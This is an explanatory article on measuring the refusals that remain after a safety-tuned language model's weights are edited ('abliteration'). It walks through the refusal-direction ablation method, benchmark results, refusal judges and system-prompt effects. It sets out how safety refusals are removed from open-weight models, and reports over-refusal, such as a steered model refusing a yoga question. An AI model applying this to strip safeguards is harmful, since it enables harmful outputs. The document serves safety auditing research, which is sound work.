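# The refusal floor: measuring the refusals that remain after a safety-tuned model's weights are edited

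## What a refusal floor is and what the edit removes

A refusal floor is the share of harmful test prompts that a language model still refuses after someone has edited its weights to stop it refusing. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests as released, and 12 of the same 100 after the edit, its refusal floor on that test is 12%. The term is not established. Researchers who measure it mostly write "residual refusal", and the value measured in an experiment is the residual refusal rate.

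Developers first train a chat model to predict text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and decline certain requests. If a user asks for help with a phishing email, the model replies that it is sorry but cannot help. This reply is a refusal, and the training that produces it is called safety tuning.

Users cannot change a closed model's safety tuning, because the model stays on the developer's servers. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report, defines open-weight models as systems whose parameters anyone can freely download and adapt, and warns that nobody can contain them after release. Anyone who has the weights can try to remove the model's refusals. One method that takes little compute removes a single direction from the model's internal activations. Refusals usually drop sharply but seldom reach zero, and people who audit these models want to know how many remain.

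### The refusal direction

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and then passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP), which works on one token at a time. Neither block replaces the list. Each reads it and adds something to it:

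x̃ = x + Attention(x), and then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

This running sum is the residual stream. McCormick (2025), in a blog tutorial, compares it to an assembly line, with every component reading from the stream and adding something back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into probabilities for the next token.

A prompt's activations are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, so the points for harmful prompts can be compared with those for harmless ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model they studied, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is the refusal direction. For example, suppose activations had two coordinates instead of thousands. If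 the harmful prompts averaged (4, 2) and the harmless ones averaged (1, 2), the difference would be (3, 0), which becomes r = (1, 0) when scaled to length one.

Directional ablation removes from an activation x whatever part of it lies along r:

x' = x − r(r·x)

Here r·x is the dot product, which gives the length of x along r provided r has length one. If r = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the dot product is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so the edit subtracts (3, 0) from x and leaves (0, 4). This sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

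The untouched second coordinate matters for the floor because it can still carry part of the signal that later layers use. Suppose that signal lies along (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). Its strength in the original activation was 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. After the edit it is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Half the signal remains, even though the ablation worked exactly as the formula specifies. Real models are far more complicated than this example, and a refusal rate can't be inferred from a dot product.

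The same operation can be applied permanently to the weights, so that no part of the model adds anything along r. Arditi and colleagues show that the two versions are equivalent, because a sum has no component along r if none of its terms do. The weight version is popularly called "abliteration". Because of the equivalence, a refusal rate measured by intervening on activations also holds for a model with edited weights. The equivalence has limits, though, because some architectures rescale a block's output before adding it to the stream. Young (2026) points out in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that this rescaling reintroduces part of the removed direction.

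### The 2024 experiment

Arditi's group first looked for a refusal circuit, meaning the particular neurons and attention heads responsible, but found only a rough outline that taught them little, as they describe in their earlier post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that all sorts of harmful requests feed into one intermediate feature and refusal depends on that feature alone. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model refusing, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

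They tested both predictions on 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. To test the prediction about erasing the direction, they used the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers topics including malware, fraud and disinformation. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of them. When the direction was ablated, the models refused less often and wrote unsafe answers.

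Arditi and colleagues also added the direction to the models' activations while the models worked on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks, and the models began to refuse them. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The two results support each other. Ablation alone might have lowered refusal by damaging something general that refusal needs, but such damage would not explain why putting the direction back in makes a model refuse a yoga question. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics also stayed within the margin of error for 11 of the 13 models, which is further evidence against general damage.

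Arditi and colleagues claim less than their paper's title might suggest. They describe it as an existence proof and say their way of extracting the direction is probably not the best one. They also leave open what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Later work has qualified the single-direction account. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for distinct kinds of refusal, and *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds a cone of them. Arditi and colleagues are inconsistent about how complete the removal is. They write in one place that the edited model "no longer refuses harmful instructions", but in their introduction they say only that the weight edit can "nearly eliminate" refusal. The refusal floor is the set of refusals that remain after the edit.

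### What the number depends on

The refusal floor is the fraction of an edited model's answers to harmful prompts that a judge labels as refusals. It depends on the edit, the prompts, the chat template, the decoding settings and the judge, so a statement like "this model has a floor of 10%" is incomplete unless all five are specified.

A clumsy edit to the weights can damage a model so badly that it produces only gibberish, which contains no refusals. A divergence cap guards against this by limiting how far the edit may shift the model's output probabilities on harmless prompts. Young caps the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. Young measures it only on the first token of each answer, which takes little compute but leaves out the rest of the answer.

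The refusal floor can depend heavily on which version of the refusal direction is removed, at least in some models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) ablated two versions, measured at different places in the text, and tested both on the same 487 prompts. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, refusal fell from 38.7% to 0.4% with one version and to 10.1% with the other. In Qwen3-8B, the choice made little difference, with refusal falling from 60.0% to 7.5% and 8.5%.

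The chat template is the set of fixed tokens that mark the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the user's turn and the start of the model's answer. Arditi and colleagues found that just leaving out the default system prompt raised an edited Llama 2 model's share of harmful answers from 22.6% to 79.9%.

Decoding is the rule for turning probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step and gives one answer per prompt. Sampling draws tokens at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Arditi's group and Young both used greedy decoding with at most 512 tokens per answer, and Young limits the conclusions to greedy decoding with the models' reasoning mode switched off.

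The measured floor also depends on the judge, which may be a list of keywords, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. The judge has to handle deflections, where the model avoids the request without openly refusing it, for instance by changing the subject or discussing why the matter is dangerous. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) used a language model to sort the answers of Gemma-2-9B-IT into refusals, deflections and neither. Before one of its ablations, all the answers to harmful prompts were refusals. Afterwards, 75% were refusals, 15% deflections and 10% neither. The floor is therefore 75% if only open refusals count and 90% if deflections count too. Either figure is defensible, but a paper has to make clear which one it reports.

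Measuring refusals requires a rule for scoring unfinished responses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* scored responses by how much harmful help they gave and counted a low average score as a refusal. Responses cut off by the length limit scored zero, which pushed the result towards refusal regardless of what the model would have written next.

### Baseline, retention and attack success

The baseline refusal rate is the share of the same prompts that the unedited model refuses. It is often well below 100%. Across the ten unedited models in Young's study, it ranged from 55.7% to 89.9% on 972 harmful prompts. A residual refusal rate of 30% would therefore be a drop of about 26 percentage points for the model with the lowest baseline and about 60 for the model with the highest.

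Conditional retention is the share of prompts refused by the unedited model that the edited model still refuses. Say a model refuses 80 of 100 prompts before the edit and 20 after it, and 18 of those 20 were among the original 80. The residual refusal rate is 20%, and conditional retention is 18/80, or 22.5%. Retention excludes the other two refusals because the unedited model did not refuse those prompts.

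Two small Qwen models in Young's study show how these measures can lead to different conclusions. The older model refused 72.1% of the prompts before editing and an average of 24.8% after four direction-based edits. The newer one went from 88.5% to 42.1%. On residual refusal alone, the newer model looks much more resistant to the edits, by about 17 percentage points. But it started about 16 points higher, so subtracting the baselines removes nearly all of that advantage. On conditional retention, the newer model kept 13.5 points more of its own refusals, but the 95% interval runs from −1.9 to +28.9, so there may be no real difference. It seems wise to report the baseline and the retention next to the floor, since readers cannot work them out from the floor alone.

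Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and it has to be measured separately, on harmless prompts. It tends to rise and fall with the refusal of harmful requests. On 350 harmless prompts, over-refusal fell significantly in 41 of Young's 42 main edited models.

The attack success rate causes more confusion than any of these. It is the share of harmful prompts that get a response judged harmful, and many papers on attacks report it instead of a refusal rate. Subtracting it from 100% does not give the refusal floor, because a response can be neither a refusal nor harmful. In an example from Arditi and colleagues, an edited Gemma 7B answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe of baking soda, citric acid, Epsom salt and optional essential oils, which makes roughly a bath bomb, not a weapon.

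Subtracting the attack success rate from 100% can overstate the refusal rate, because many answers are neither refusals nor harmful. In Young's main study, 75.1% of the answers that the judge did not label as refusals were harmful according to a separate classifier, so about a quarter were not. If the same proportion holds for a model that refuses 20% of prompts, and none of its refusals contains anything harmful, its attack success rate is about 60%. Subtracting that from 100% gives 40%, twice the true refusal rate.

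### Why a measured floor is only an upper bound

"Floor" suggests a level that refusal cannot fall below. No experiment measures that. Hold the prompts, template, decoding and judge fixed, and write R(e) for the refusal rate after an edit e. Let E be the set of all edits that respect the divergence cap. The lowest reachable rate is the minimum of R(e) over the whole of E. What an experimenter can do is try some members of E and report the rate for one of them, call it e₀. The minimum over a set is never larger than the value at any one member, so

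R(e₀) ≥ min R(e), taken over all e in E

and the reported number is an upper bound on the lowest rate that some edit could reach (leaving aside errors in measuring R itself).

The minimum also depends on the cap. A looser cap lets more edits into E, which can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. With no cap, the minimum is presumably zero and uninformative, because an edit that wrecked the model would count as a success. A cap doesn't always protect capability, however. In Young's study, the two largest capability losses came from edits that stayed within the cap.

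Young calls residual refusal under a fixed search budget "an upper bound, not a floor", and the study's results support this. Young tested eight edited models that other people had made public, and four of them refused less than the best edit Young had selected for the same original. The figures were 1.4% against 14.0% for Qwen3.8-27B, and 0.7% against 10.8% for Olmo-3.1-32B. The comparison is not quite equal, because the public versions had moved further from their originals, although their average benchmark scores changed by less than a point. Even so, 14.0% would have been too high by a factor of ten as an estimate of Qwen3.8-27B's refusal floor.

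The study's widest gap between edits is on Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89.3% of the harmful prompts before editing. It refused 90.1% after one edit and 0.6% after another, though a recheck put the second edit just over the divergence cap. Both residual refusal rates come from the same prompts and the same judge. The second result shows that this model's refusal rate can fall to 0.6% or lower at roughly that divergence, so the 90.1% is evidence only that the first edit failed.

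## How a response is judged to be a refusal

A judge takes a model's response, usually together with the prompt, and returns a label. Most judges in this literature choose between two labels, refusal and not a refusal. Many responses are easy to label, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", which is clearly a refusal. Responses that partly refuse, or that neither refuse nor help, are harder to label.

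Suppose someone trains a model to refuse questions about hot sauce, as a harmless stand-in for harmful topics, and someone else then edits its weights. A user asks the edited model for a very hot chilli sauce. The table shows four invented responses, each labelled by a keyword list and by two rules that a careful reader might apply.

| Response | Keyword list | Rule: the model openly declines | Rule: the model gives no real help |
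|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I must warn you that chillies burn skin. Wear gloves, simmer ten of them in vinegar for 20 minutes, then blend." | Refusal | Not a refusal | Not a refusal |
| "That recipe stays in the drawer. Ask about tomato soup instead." | Not a refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| "Chillies came to Europe from the Americas, and cooks have argued about their heat ever since." | Not a refusal | Not a refusal | Refusal |
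| "sauce sauce sauce sauce sauce" | Not a refusal | Not a refusal | Refusal |

The keyword list and the "openly declines" rule both give a refusal rate of 25%, but they count different responses as refusals. The "no real help" rule gives 75%.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a widely used refusal test, adopts the "no real help" rule. A response counts as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly assists with the request, even if it opens with an apology. Everything else counts as a refusal, including nonsense and responses that begin "Sure, here is" but then provide nothing. Young instead uses a simple check to flag empty, repetitive or mostly unprintable responses, and counts these as not refused in the breakdown of outcomes. If an edit reduced a model to gibberish, its refusal rate would be 100% under the *SORRY-Bench* rule and 0% under Young's. This difference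 barely affects Young's results, because the check flagged at most 0.6% of the responses of any original or main edited model.

### Keyword lists

The simplest judge is a program that searches the response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and labels the response a refusal if it finds one. The program ignores the prompt and the rest of the response. It therefore counts a response that apologises and then gives a chilli recipe as a refusal, and it misses a response that withholds the recipe without using a stock phrase.

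Young expected keyword matching to miss more refusals than it falsely flagged. One unreviewed comparison by practitioners gave some support for this, since keyword matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts while a language-model judge found more than 33. To test this, Young compared a list of 33 phrases with WildGuard, a classifier trained to label refusals, on the same responses from 42 edited models.

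The result depended on how much of each response the program searched. Over the first 100 tokens, keyword matching counted 0.5 percentage points more refusals than WildGuard on average, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to +1.9. Over the full response, up to 512 tokens, it counted 8.4 points more, so the expected undercount did not appear at either length.

Long answers account for the extra matches. Keyword matching gave a refusal rate 17.7 points higher than WildGuard's among responses that reached the 512-token limit, and 1.2 points lower, which is within the margin of error, among those that ended before it. A long answer has more room for a late warning that matches a keyword, such as "I cannot recommend doing this without gloves", and WildGuard tends to label these answers as compliance.

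The average gap at 100 tokens is only 0.5 points because errors in opposite directions cancel across models. The keyword count was higher for 24 models and lower for 18, and the two counts for a single model differed by 7.0 points on average. The errors don't cancel when someone audits only one model, and if that model's refusal floor is around 10%, a 7-point error is more than half the size of the floor itself.

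Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel in the totals. Of the 40,824 full responses, 7,503 were labelled refusals by keyword matching but not by WildGuard, and 4,059 by WildGuard but not by keyword matching. The two judges therefore disagreed on 11,562 responses (28%), although the net difference is only the 8.4 points above.

The gap was wider still on the eight edited models that other people had released. Their refusal rate was 22.9% when judged by keywords over full responses and 6.4% when judged by WildGuard, so the choice of judge changes the measured floor more than threefold.

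### Classifiers and prompted language models

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following a list. WildGuard takes the prompt and the response, and labels separately whether the response refuses and whether it is harmful. Other classifiers in common use have no refusal label. Meta's Llama Guard labels a response safe or unsafe, and the HarmBench classifier labels harmful compliance.

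The alternative is to have a general-purpose language model apply a written rule. This is more flexible, because researchers can change the question by editing the instructions. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, for example, used GPT-4o-mini to score each response's compliance from 0 to 5 and to label some responses with a refusal type. The two kinds of judge overlap, since many safety classifiers are language models with extra training, and Young calls one of them, WildGuard, a language-model judge.

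Both kinds can recognise a refusal that contains no stock phrase, which a keyword list can't, but they are less reliable on mixed responses. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared several judges on the same responses in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*. They describe the kinds of response that judges typically misclassify: a cautious preface followed by real guidance, a redirection that sounds like policy but never declines, and general safety advice. Small open models used as judges tended to miss refusals that were indirect or mixed with partial help. Larger judges also make mistakes, and Young cites a hand audit in which a language-model judge counted too many refusals among answers that came with disclaimers.

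A judge model sometimes refuses to give a verdict. When Xie and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to reason step by step before labelling each response, it often refused because of the unsafe instruction it had been shown. They counted these refusals as disagreements with the human label, and the model scored far worse than chance.

Models are also unreliable at labelling their own responses. When Agnihotri and colleagues had models label their own responses to harmful prompts, SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all of theirs as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 labelled as answers. The mismatch with ChatGPT-5's labels was larger for edited models.

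Overlap between the judge's training and that of the model under test is a less obvious problem. WildGuard comes from the developer of the OLMo models, and the fine-tuning data of both OLMo releases in Young's study include about 50,000 prompts from WildGuard's training set. Young therefore checked the results with a second judge, Qwen3Guard. With WildGuard as the judge, the newer OLMo model kept 36.9 points more refusal than the older one after direction-based edits. With Qwen3Guard, the difference was somewhat smaller, at 32.3 points, but the finding held.

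### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement between two judges can mislead, because judges who label at random will often agree by luck. If both label 90% of responses as refusals, they will agree on 82% of them even if neither looks at the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With P_o for the observed share of agreement and P_e for the share expected by chance,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

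For example, in Young's counts for the ten unedited models, keywords and WildGuard agreed on 91.7% of full responses. Keywords labelled 82.8% of them refusals and WildGuard 80.2%. Two judges labelling at random at those rates would agree on "refusal" for 0.828 × 0.802 = 66.4% of responses and on "not a refusal" for 0.172 × 0.198 = 3.4%, so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 69.8%. Kappa is then (0.917 − 0.698) / (1 − 0.698), or about 0.73.

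For the 32 edited models in Young's main study, kappa was only 0.40, or 0.39 with ten edits of two smaller models included. By contrast, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard agreed with a kappa of 0.82 on the edited models.

Kappa can drop for a reason unrelated to the quality of the judges. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, explains that when one label dominates, P_e, the agreement expected by chance, gets close to 1, and a few disagreements can lower the score sharply. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), human raters agreed on whether the model refused for 90.3% of responses, with a kappa of 0.82. They agreed on whether the text was coherent for 85.2% of responses, but the kappa was only 0.24, because nearly all the text was coherent and high agreement was expected by chance.

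This can't explain Young's result, because the two labels were closer to an even split after editing, which lowers P_e, and raw agreement between keyword matching and WildGuard fell from 91.7% to 71.8%. Young notes earlier work in which keyword matching stayed within 5.5 points of a GPT-4 judge on six unmodified models, so a keyword list that passes a check on the original model may still fail on the edited one.

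The problem with kappa arises for models with very low floors. Suppose two judges each label 2 of 100 responses as refusals, with no overlap. They agree on 96 responses, but kappa is about −0.02. This low value matters because the few responses labeled as refusals determine the floor, and here both judges find a rate of 2% without agreeing on a single refusal. It seems best to report raw agreement and both judges' rates alongside kappa, as Young does.

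The agreement of 0.82 between WildGuard and Qwen3Guard doesn't show that their judgments are correct, since two language models can make the same mistakes. Young didn't have people check the judgments, and says that when keyword matching and the judges disagree, neither can be called correct.

### Checks against people

Automatic methods for judging refusals are usually checked against human labels. Xie and colleagues ran the largest such check among the studies here. Six of them labelled 7,040 responses from various models, half to plain unsafe instructions and half to versions altered by methods such as translation, encoding and persuasion. They labelled 69.6% of the responses as refusals. On the 4,400 responses set aside for testing, keyword matching had a kappa of 0.37 with the human labels, and WildGuard had 0.61. GPT-4o reached 0.79 with written instructions. Mistral-7B, a much smaller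 model, reached 0.81 after they trained it on some of their labels. It took about 11 seconds to label a full set of responses, compared with about 260 for GPT-4o.

If each judge labeled responses as refusals as often as the human raters did, WildGuard's kappa of 0.61 would correspond to agreement with the raters on about 83% of responses, and keyword matching's 0.37 to about 73%. WildGuard would then be wrong on roughly one response in six, and keyword matching on one in four.

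The definition of refusal probably accounts for some of these apparent errors. *SORRY-Bench* counts it as a refusal when a model garbles an encoded request or only repeats a translated one. A judge that looks for an actual refusal would label the same response differently and be counted wrong. The 0.61 may therefore reflect the mismatch between the two definitions as much as WildGuard's errors. Young also points out that nobody has validated WildGuard against human labels on responses from edited models.

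Agnihotri and colleagues included edited models when they checked other judges. They gave ten prompts, five harmful and five harmless, to ten models, each before and after an edit to its activations. Two annotators labelled all 200 responses, agreed on 195, and then settled on a label for each of the other five. ChatGPT-5's labels correlated with the human labels at about 0.98, GLM-4's at about 0.79, and a keyword rule's at about 0.75. Smaller open models did worse, and GPT-oss's correlation was negative.

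The 0.98 correlation is limited evidence of ChatGPT-5's accuracy because Agnihotri and colleagues calculated it from the number of refused and not-refused responses per system, not from the labels of individual responses. If a judge misses one refusal and wrongly counts another for the same system, the errors cancel and the totals stay the same. The 200 responses also came from only ten prompts, so they are not 200 independent tests, and the prompts may not include the kinds of request that ChatGPT-5 mislabels. The result is a decent reason to prefer ChatGPT-5 over the other judges in that study, but it doesn't establish how often ChatGPT-5 mislabels responses from edited models.

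An automatic judge with a good overall score can also be badly wrong in one experimental condition. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, raters assessed responses without knowing the model, the condition or the automatic judge's label. The judge, Llama Guard, agreed with their consensus on whether the model gave meaningful help for 94.8% of 97 responses. But for a random control condition on one model, RWKV, it put the attack success rate at 32.3%, while the raters found far fewer successes. This error worked against the study's own claim, though it could as easily have worked in the claim's favour.

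The human raters in that study also disagreed with each other on about one response in ten when asked whether the model had refused. Human labels are still the best available reference, and Young recommends using them where they help most, by having people label a random sample of the responses on which the automatic judges disagree and a smaller sample of those on which they agree, to catch errors that the judges share.

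### Deflections after an edit

If the only labels are "refusal" and "not a refusal", a judge has to give one of them to deflections, such as the response about the history of chillies. Editing a model's weights can make deflections more common.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* measured this in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Its edits switched off groups of learned features, which is related to but different from the standard edit of removing a single direction. One edit targeted features linked to harmful requests, and another targeted features linked to questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" A language model gave each response one of three labels, and a separate classifier checked for refusal phrases. Each row of the table is based on 20 prompts, so one response changes a result by 5 percentage points.

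| Prompts | Edit | Open refusal | Deflection | Neither | Refusals by phrase classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Before | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmful | After | 70% | 5% | 25% | 55% |
| About the model | Before | 65% | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| About the model | After | 40% | 50% | 10% | 35% |

By the phrase classifier's count, the second edit cut refusals of questions about the model from 100% to 35%, but the three-way labels suggest that it achieved very little. The model still avoided the question in 90% of its responses, though it deflected more often than before. The compliance scores also suggest little change, rising by an average of only 0.20 on the five-point scale, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.55.

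Before the edit, the phrase classifier counted deflections as refusals, which is why it reached 100%. Afterwards it missed most of them, presumably because the wording had changed. After an edit at a later stage of the network, responses to harmful prompts shifted from "I cannot provide instructions" towards warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". A list of first-person refusal phrases would miss such a warning, even when the model gives no help.

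The 50% deflection rate shouldn't count toward a refusal floor because it comes from questions about a system prompt, which are not harmful requests. On harmful prompts, deflections made up only 5% to 15% of responses after the edits (one to three out of 20). These counts are too small to estimate how common deflection is after a standard edit, but adding a third label for deflections would take little work.

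### Refused, harmful and competent

A judge's "not refused" label doesn't mean that a response is harmful or that it would work. Gemma 7B's bath-bomb recipe, for example, was labeled "not refused" but is harmless, and harmful content may still be factually wrong.

Some studies merge the first two questions. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) checked WildGuard's refusal labels against Llama Guard, which only labels responses safe or unsafe, by treating "safe" as "refused" and "unsafe" as "complied". The two agreed on 186 of 200 responses, with a kappa of 0.84. This agreement is high, but the method works only if nearly every response is either a refusal or harmful, because deflections, gibberish and harmless answers would all count as refusals. Editing a model's weights can make such responses more common, and the check included only models with and without a compressed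 KV cache, none of which had their refusals edited out.

Replacing a refusal rate with a harmfulness rate also adds a new source of disagreement, because harmfulness is harder to agree on than refusal. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) ran three automatic harmfulness judges on the same responses. Llama Guard labelled 14% of them harmful, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Agreement on individual responses, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 between pairs of judges. The judges were sensitive to different topics, with WildGuard reacting more strongly to hate speech and sexual harassment.

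The HarmBench classifier labeled about three-quarters of the unrefused responses in Young's main study as harmful, but that figure doesn't measure competence. Across all 42 edited models, 65.8% of the unrefused responses were cut off by the length limit, so a judge could tell that the model had started to comply but not whether it would have completed the task.

Measuring competence takes a test with right and wrong answers. Young cites work by David and Gervais in which an edit raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study Young cites, researchers trained models to refuse harmless topics, so that they could grade the answers safely, and then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. That figure is a worst case and comes from jailbreaks, so it can't be applied to edited models, but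 it shows how much a drop in refusals can overstate the useful help a model gives.

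## How test prompts and chat templates change the rate

Even with a fixed judge, the refusal floor depends on the requests a model gets and the text around them. An edited model may refuse far more often on one benchmark than another, or with one system prompt than another.

### What the benchmarks contain

Young pooled 972 harmful prompts from four public benchmarks and a bank of requests for malicious code. The last column shows how many prompts match the collection used to make the edits.

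| Source | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Share of the 972 | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 100 | 10.3% | 17 |
| HarmBench (plain requests) | 159 | none | 16.4% | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | none | 32.2% | 26 |
| XSTest | 200 | 250 | 20.6% | 0 |
| Malicious-code bank | 200 | none | 20.6% | 0 |

JailbreakBench has harmful requests divided evenly among ten categories, and harmless requests on similar themes. HarmBench is larger and also includes requests for copyrighted text and requests that come with a passage of context, but Young used only the plain requests from its test set. StrongREJECT covers six categories, including disinformation, violence and illegal goods, and its requests are specific enough that a judge can tell a useful answer from a vague one.

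XSTest is instead designed to catch over-refusal. Its harmless prompts sound dangerous ("How do I kill a Python process?"), and its harmful prompts are similarly worded questions that are dangerous. Most of the prompts are a single short sentence.

*SORRY-Bench*, which Young did not use, has 440 instructions, ten in each of 44 categories, plus reworded, translated and encoded versions of them. Some categories cover unqualified medical or legal advice, which many models give readily, so a model's baseline refusal rate can be lower there than on a benchmark that covers only crimes.

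A pooled rate weights each benchmark by its number of prompts. If benchmark i has nᵢ prompts and the model refuses a share Rᵢ of them, the pooled rate is

R = (n₁R₁ + n₂R₂ + … + n_kR_k) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_k)

If an edited model refuses 5% of StrongREJECT, 40% of the malicious-code prompts and 10% of everything else in Young's mix, its pooled floor is (313 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.40 + 459 × 0.10) / 972, or 14.6%. More than half of the refusals come from the code prompts, although these are a fifth of the set. Each benchmark counts in proportion to its number of prompts, which has nothing to do with how often people make such requests.

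### Overlap with the prompts used to make the edit

Editing a model this way requires example harmful prompts, and the edit may work better on those prompts than on others. If the test includes them, the measured floor can be lower than it would be on new requests.

Young compared the 972 harmful test prompts with the 520 requests in the collection that supplied the prompts for the edits. There were 36 exact matches and 8 near matches, a total of 44 (4.5% of the test prompts). Young flagged these prompts but kept them in the main results, and also reported results without them.

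A near match needed similar spelling and a word overlap of at least 0.6. Word overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both prompts. "Write a recipe for very hot chilli sauce" and "Give me a recipe for very hot chilli sauce" share 7 of 10 distinct words, so they would match at 0.7. The check can't find paraphrases such as "How do I cook a condiment that burns the tongue?", so the 44 are a minimum.

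The overlap is too small to change the pooled rate much. If a model refused 10% of the other 928 prompts and none of the 44 overlapping prompts, its pooled rate would be 9.5%. On JailbreakBench alone, where 17 of the 100 prompts match, the same behaviour would give 8.3%. Two of Young's comparisons between older and newer models were no longer statistically significant without the 44 prompts. This is weak evidence that overlap distorted them, because both differences were under 5 points and only just significant to begin with, and a smaller sample makes significance harder to reach.

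Overlap between the test prompts and a model's safety training would instead raise the floor. The four public benchmarks appeared between August 2023 and April 2024, before the oldest model in the study, so any of the developers could have trained on them. A model trained to refuse those exact requests might refuse them more firmly than similar ones it had never seen. The malicious-code bank is a useful check because it dates from May 2026 and is older than only one of the ten models, but Young compiled it and describes it in a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed.

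### Different prompts, opposite verdicts

Young mainly asked whether newer models keep more refusal after editing than their predecessors. The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points, separately for the public benchmarks and the code bank. The columns for edited models show averages over each model's direction-based edits.

| Pair | Unedited, public | Unedited, code | Edited, public | Edited, code |
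|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (larger) | +5.3 | +43.2 | +11.0 | +9.4 |
| Gemma | −5.7 | +27.0 | −6.8 | +49.3 |
| OLMo | −0.3 | +5.0 | +45.2 | +4.8 |
| Mistral Small | +20.5 | +8.0 | −1.6 | +0.2 |
| Qwen (smaller) | +9.5 | +43.0 | +20.2 | +5.9 |

Which of the two Gemma models refuses more after editing depends on the prompts. The newer model's refusal rate was 49.3 percentage points higher than the older one's on the malicious-code prompts, but 6.8 points lower on the public benchmarks. To an auditor who used only one of these sets, the newer model would appear to resist editing either much better or slightly worse than the older one.

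The pooled difference over all 972 prompts is +4.7 points, but its sign depends on the share of code prompts. If that share is w, the pooled difference is 49.3w − 6.8(1 − w), which is zero at w = 0.12. Young's share is 0.21. With half as many code prompts, the newer Gemma would have appeared marginally easier to edit.

Much of this split existed before any editing. The unedited newer Gemma already refused 27.0 points more of the code prompts than the older one, and 5.7 points fewer of the public ones. Subtracting those baselines leaves +22.3 points on code and −1.1 on the public sets, so the two results conflict less, but the code difference is still large. The Gemma average also includes an edit that did not lower the newer model's refusal rate. Without that edit, the pooled difference falls from +4.7 to −1.1 points.

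The OLMo pair instead differs mainly on the public benchmarks, by +45.2 points compared with +4.8 on code. Many edited models in the study refused none of the code prompts, and two models that both refuse 0% show no difference on code, however much they differ on other requests. The small code figure therefore doesn't show that the two OLMo models are equally resistant to editing.

In the larger Qwen pair, the newer model as released refused 43.2 percentage points more of the code prompts than the older one. After direction-based edits, the gap was 9.4 points. Comparing only the unedited models could therefore overstate the newer model's gain in safety.

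### System prompts

Evaluators choose the system prompt that goes into the chat template, and this choice can matter more than the edit.

Arditi and colleagues tested edited models on HarmBench's 159 plain requests, with and without each model's default system prompt. They reported attack success rates, not refusal rates.

| Edited model | Default system prompt | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
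| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With the default system prompt, the edit seems to have barely affected Llama-2 70B. Without that prompt, the same edited model gave harmful answers to well over half the requests. Removing the system prompt made little difference to the three Qwen models, two of which gave slightly fewer harmful answers without it.

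The wording of the default prompts doesn't explain the gap by itself. Llama-2's prompt is a paragraph of instructions to be safe and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's reads only "You are a helpful assistant." When Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, attack success fell from 79.2% to 75.5% for Qwen 7B and from 84.3% to 78.0% for Qwen 14B, a drop of about six and ten answers out of 159, respectively.

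Arditi and colleagues then ran the two edited 7B models with twelve different system prompts. Ten asked for safe or ethical behaviour, ranging from "Be helpful and safe" to a long paragraph, and the other two were an empty prompt and no prompt at all. Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% attack success with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9. They suggest that Llama-2 models respond more strongly to system-level instructions in general, and leave a systematic study to others. These models date from 2023, so the numbers may not apply to current ones, but the test takes little compute to repeat.

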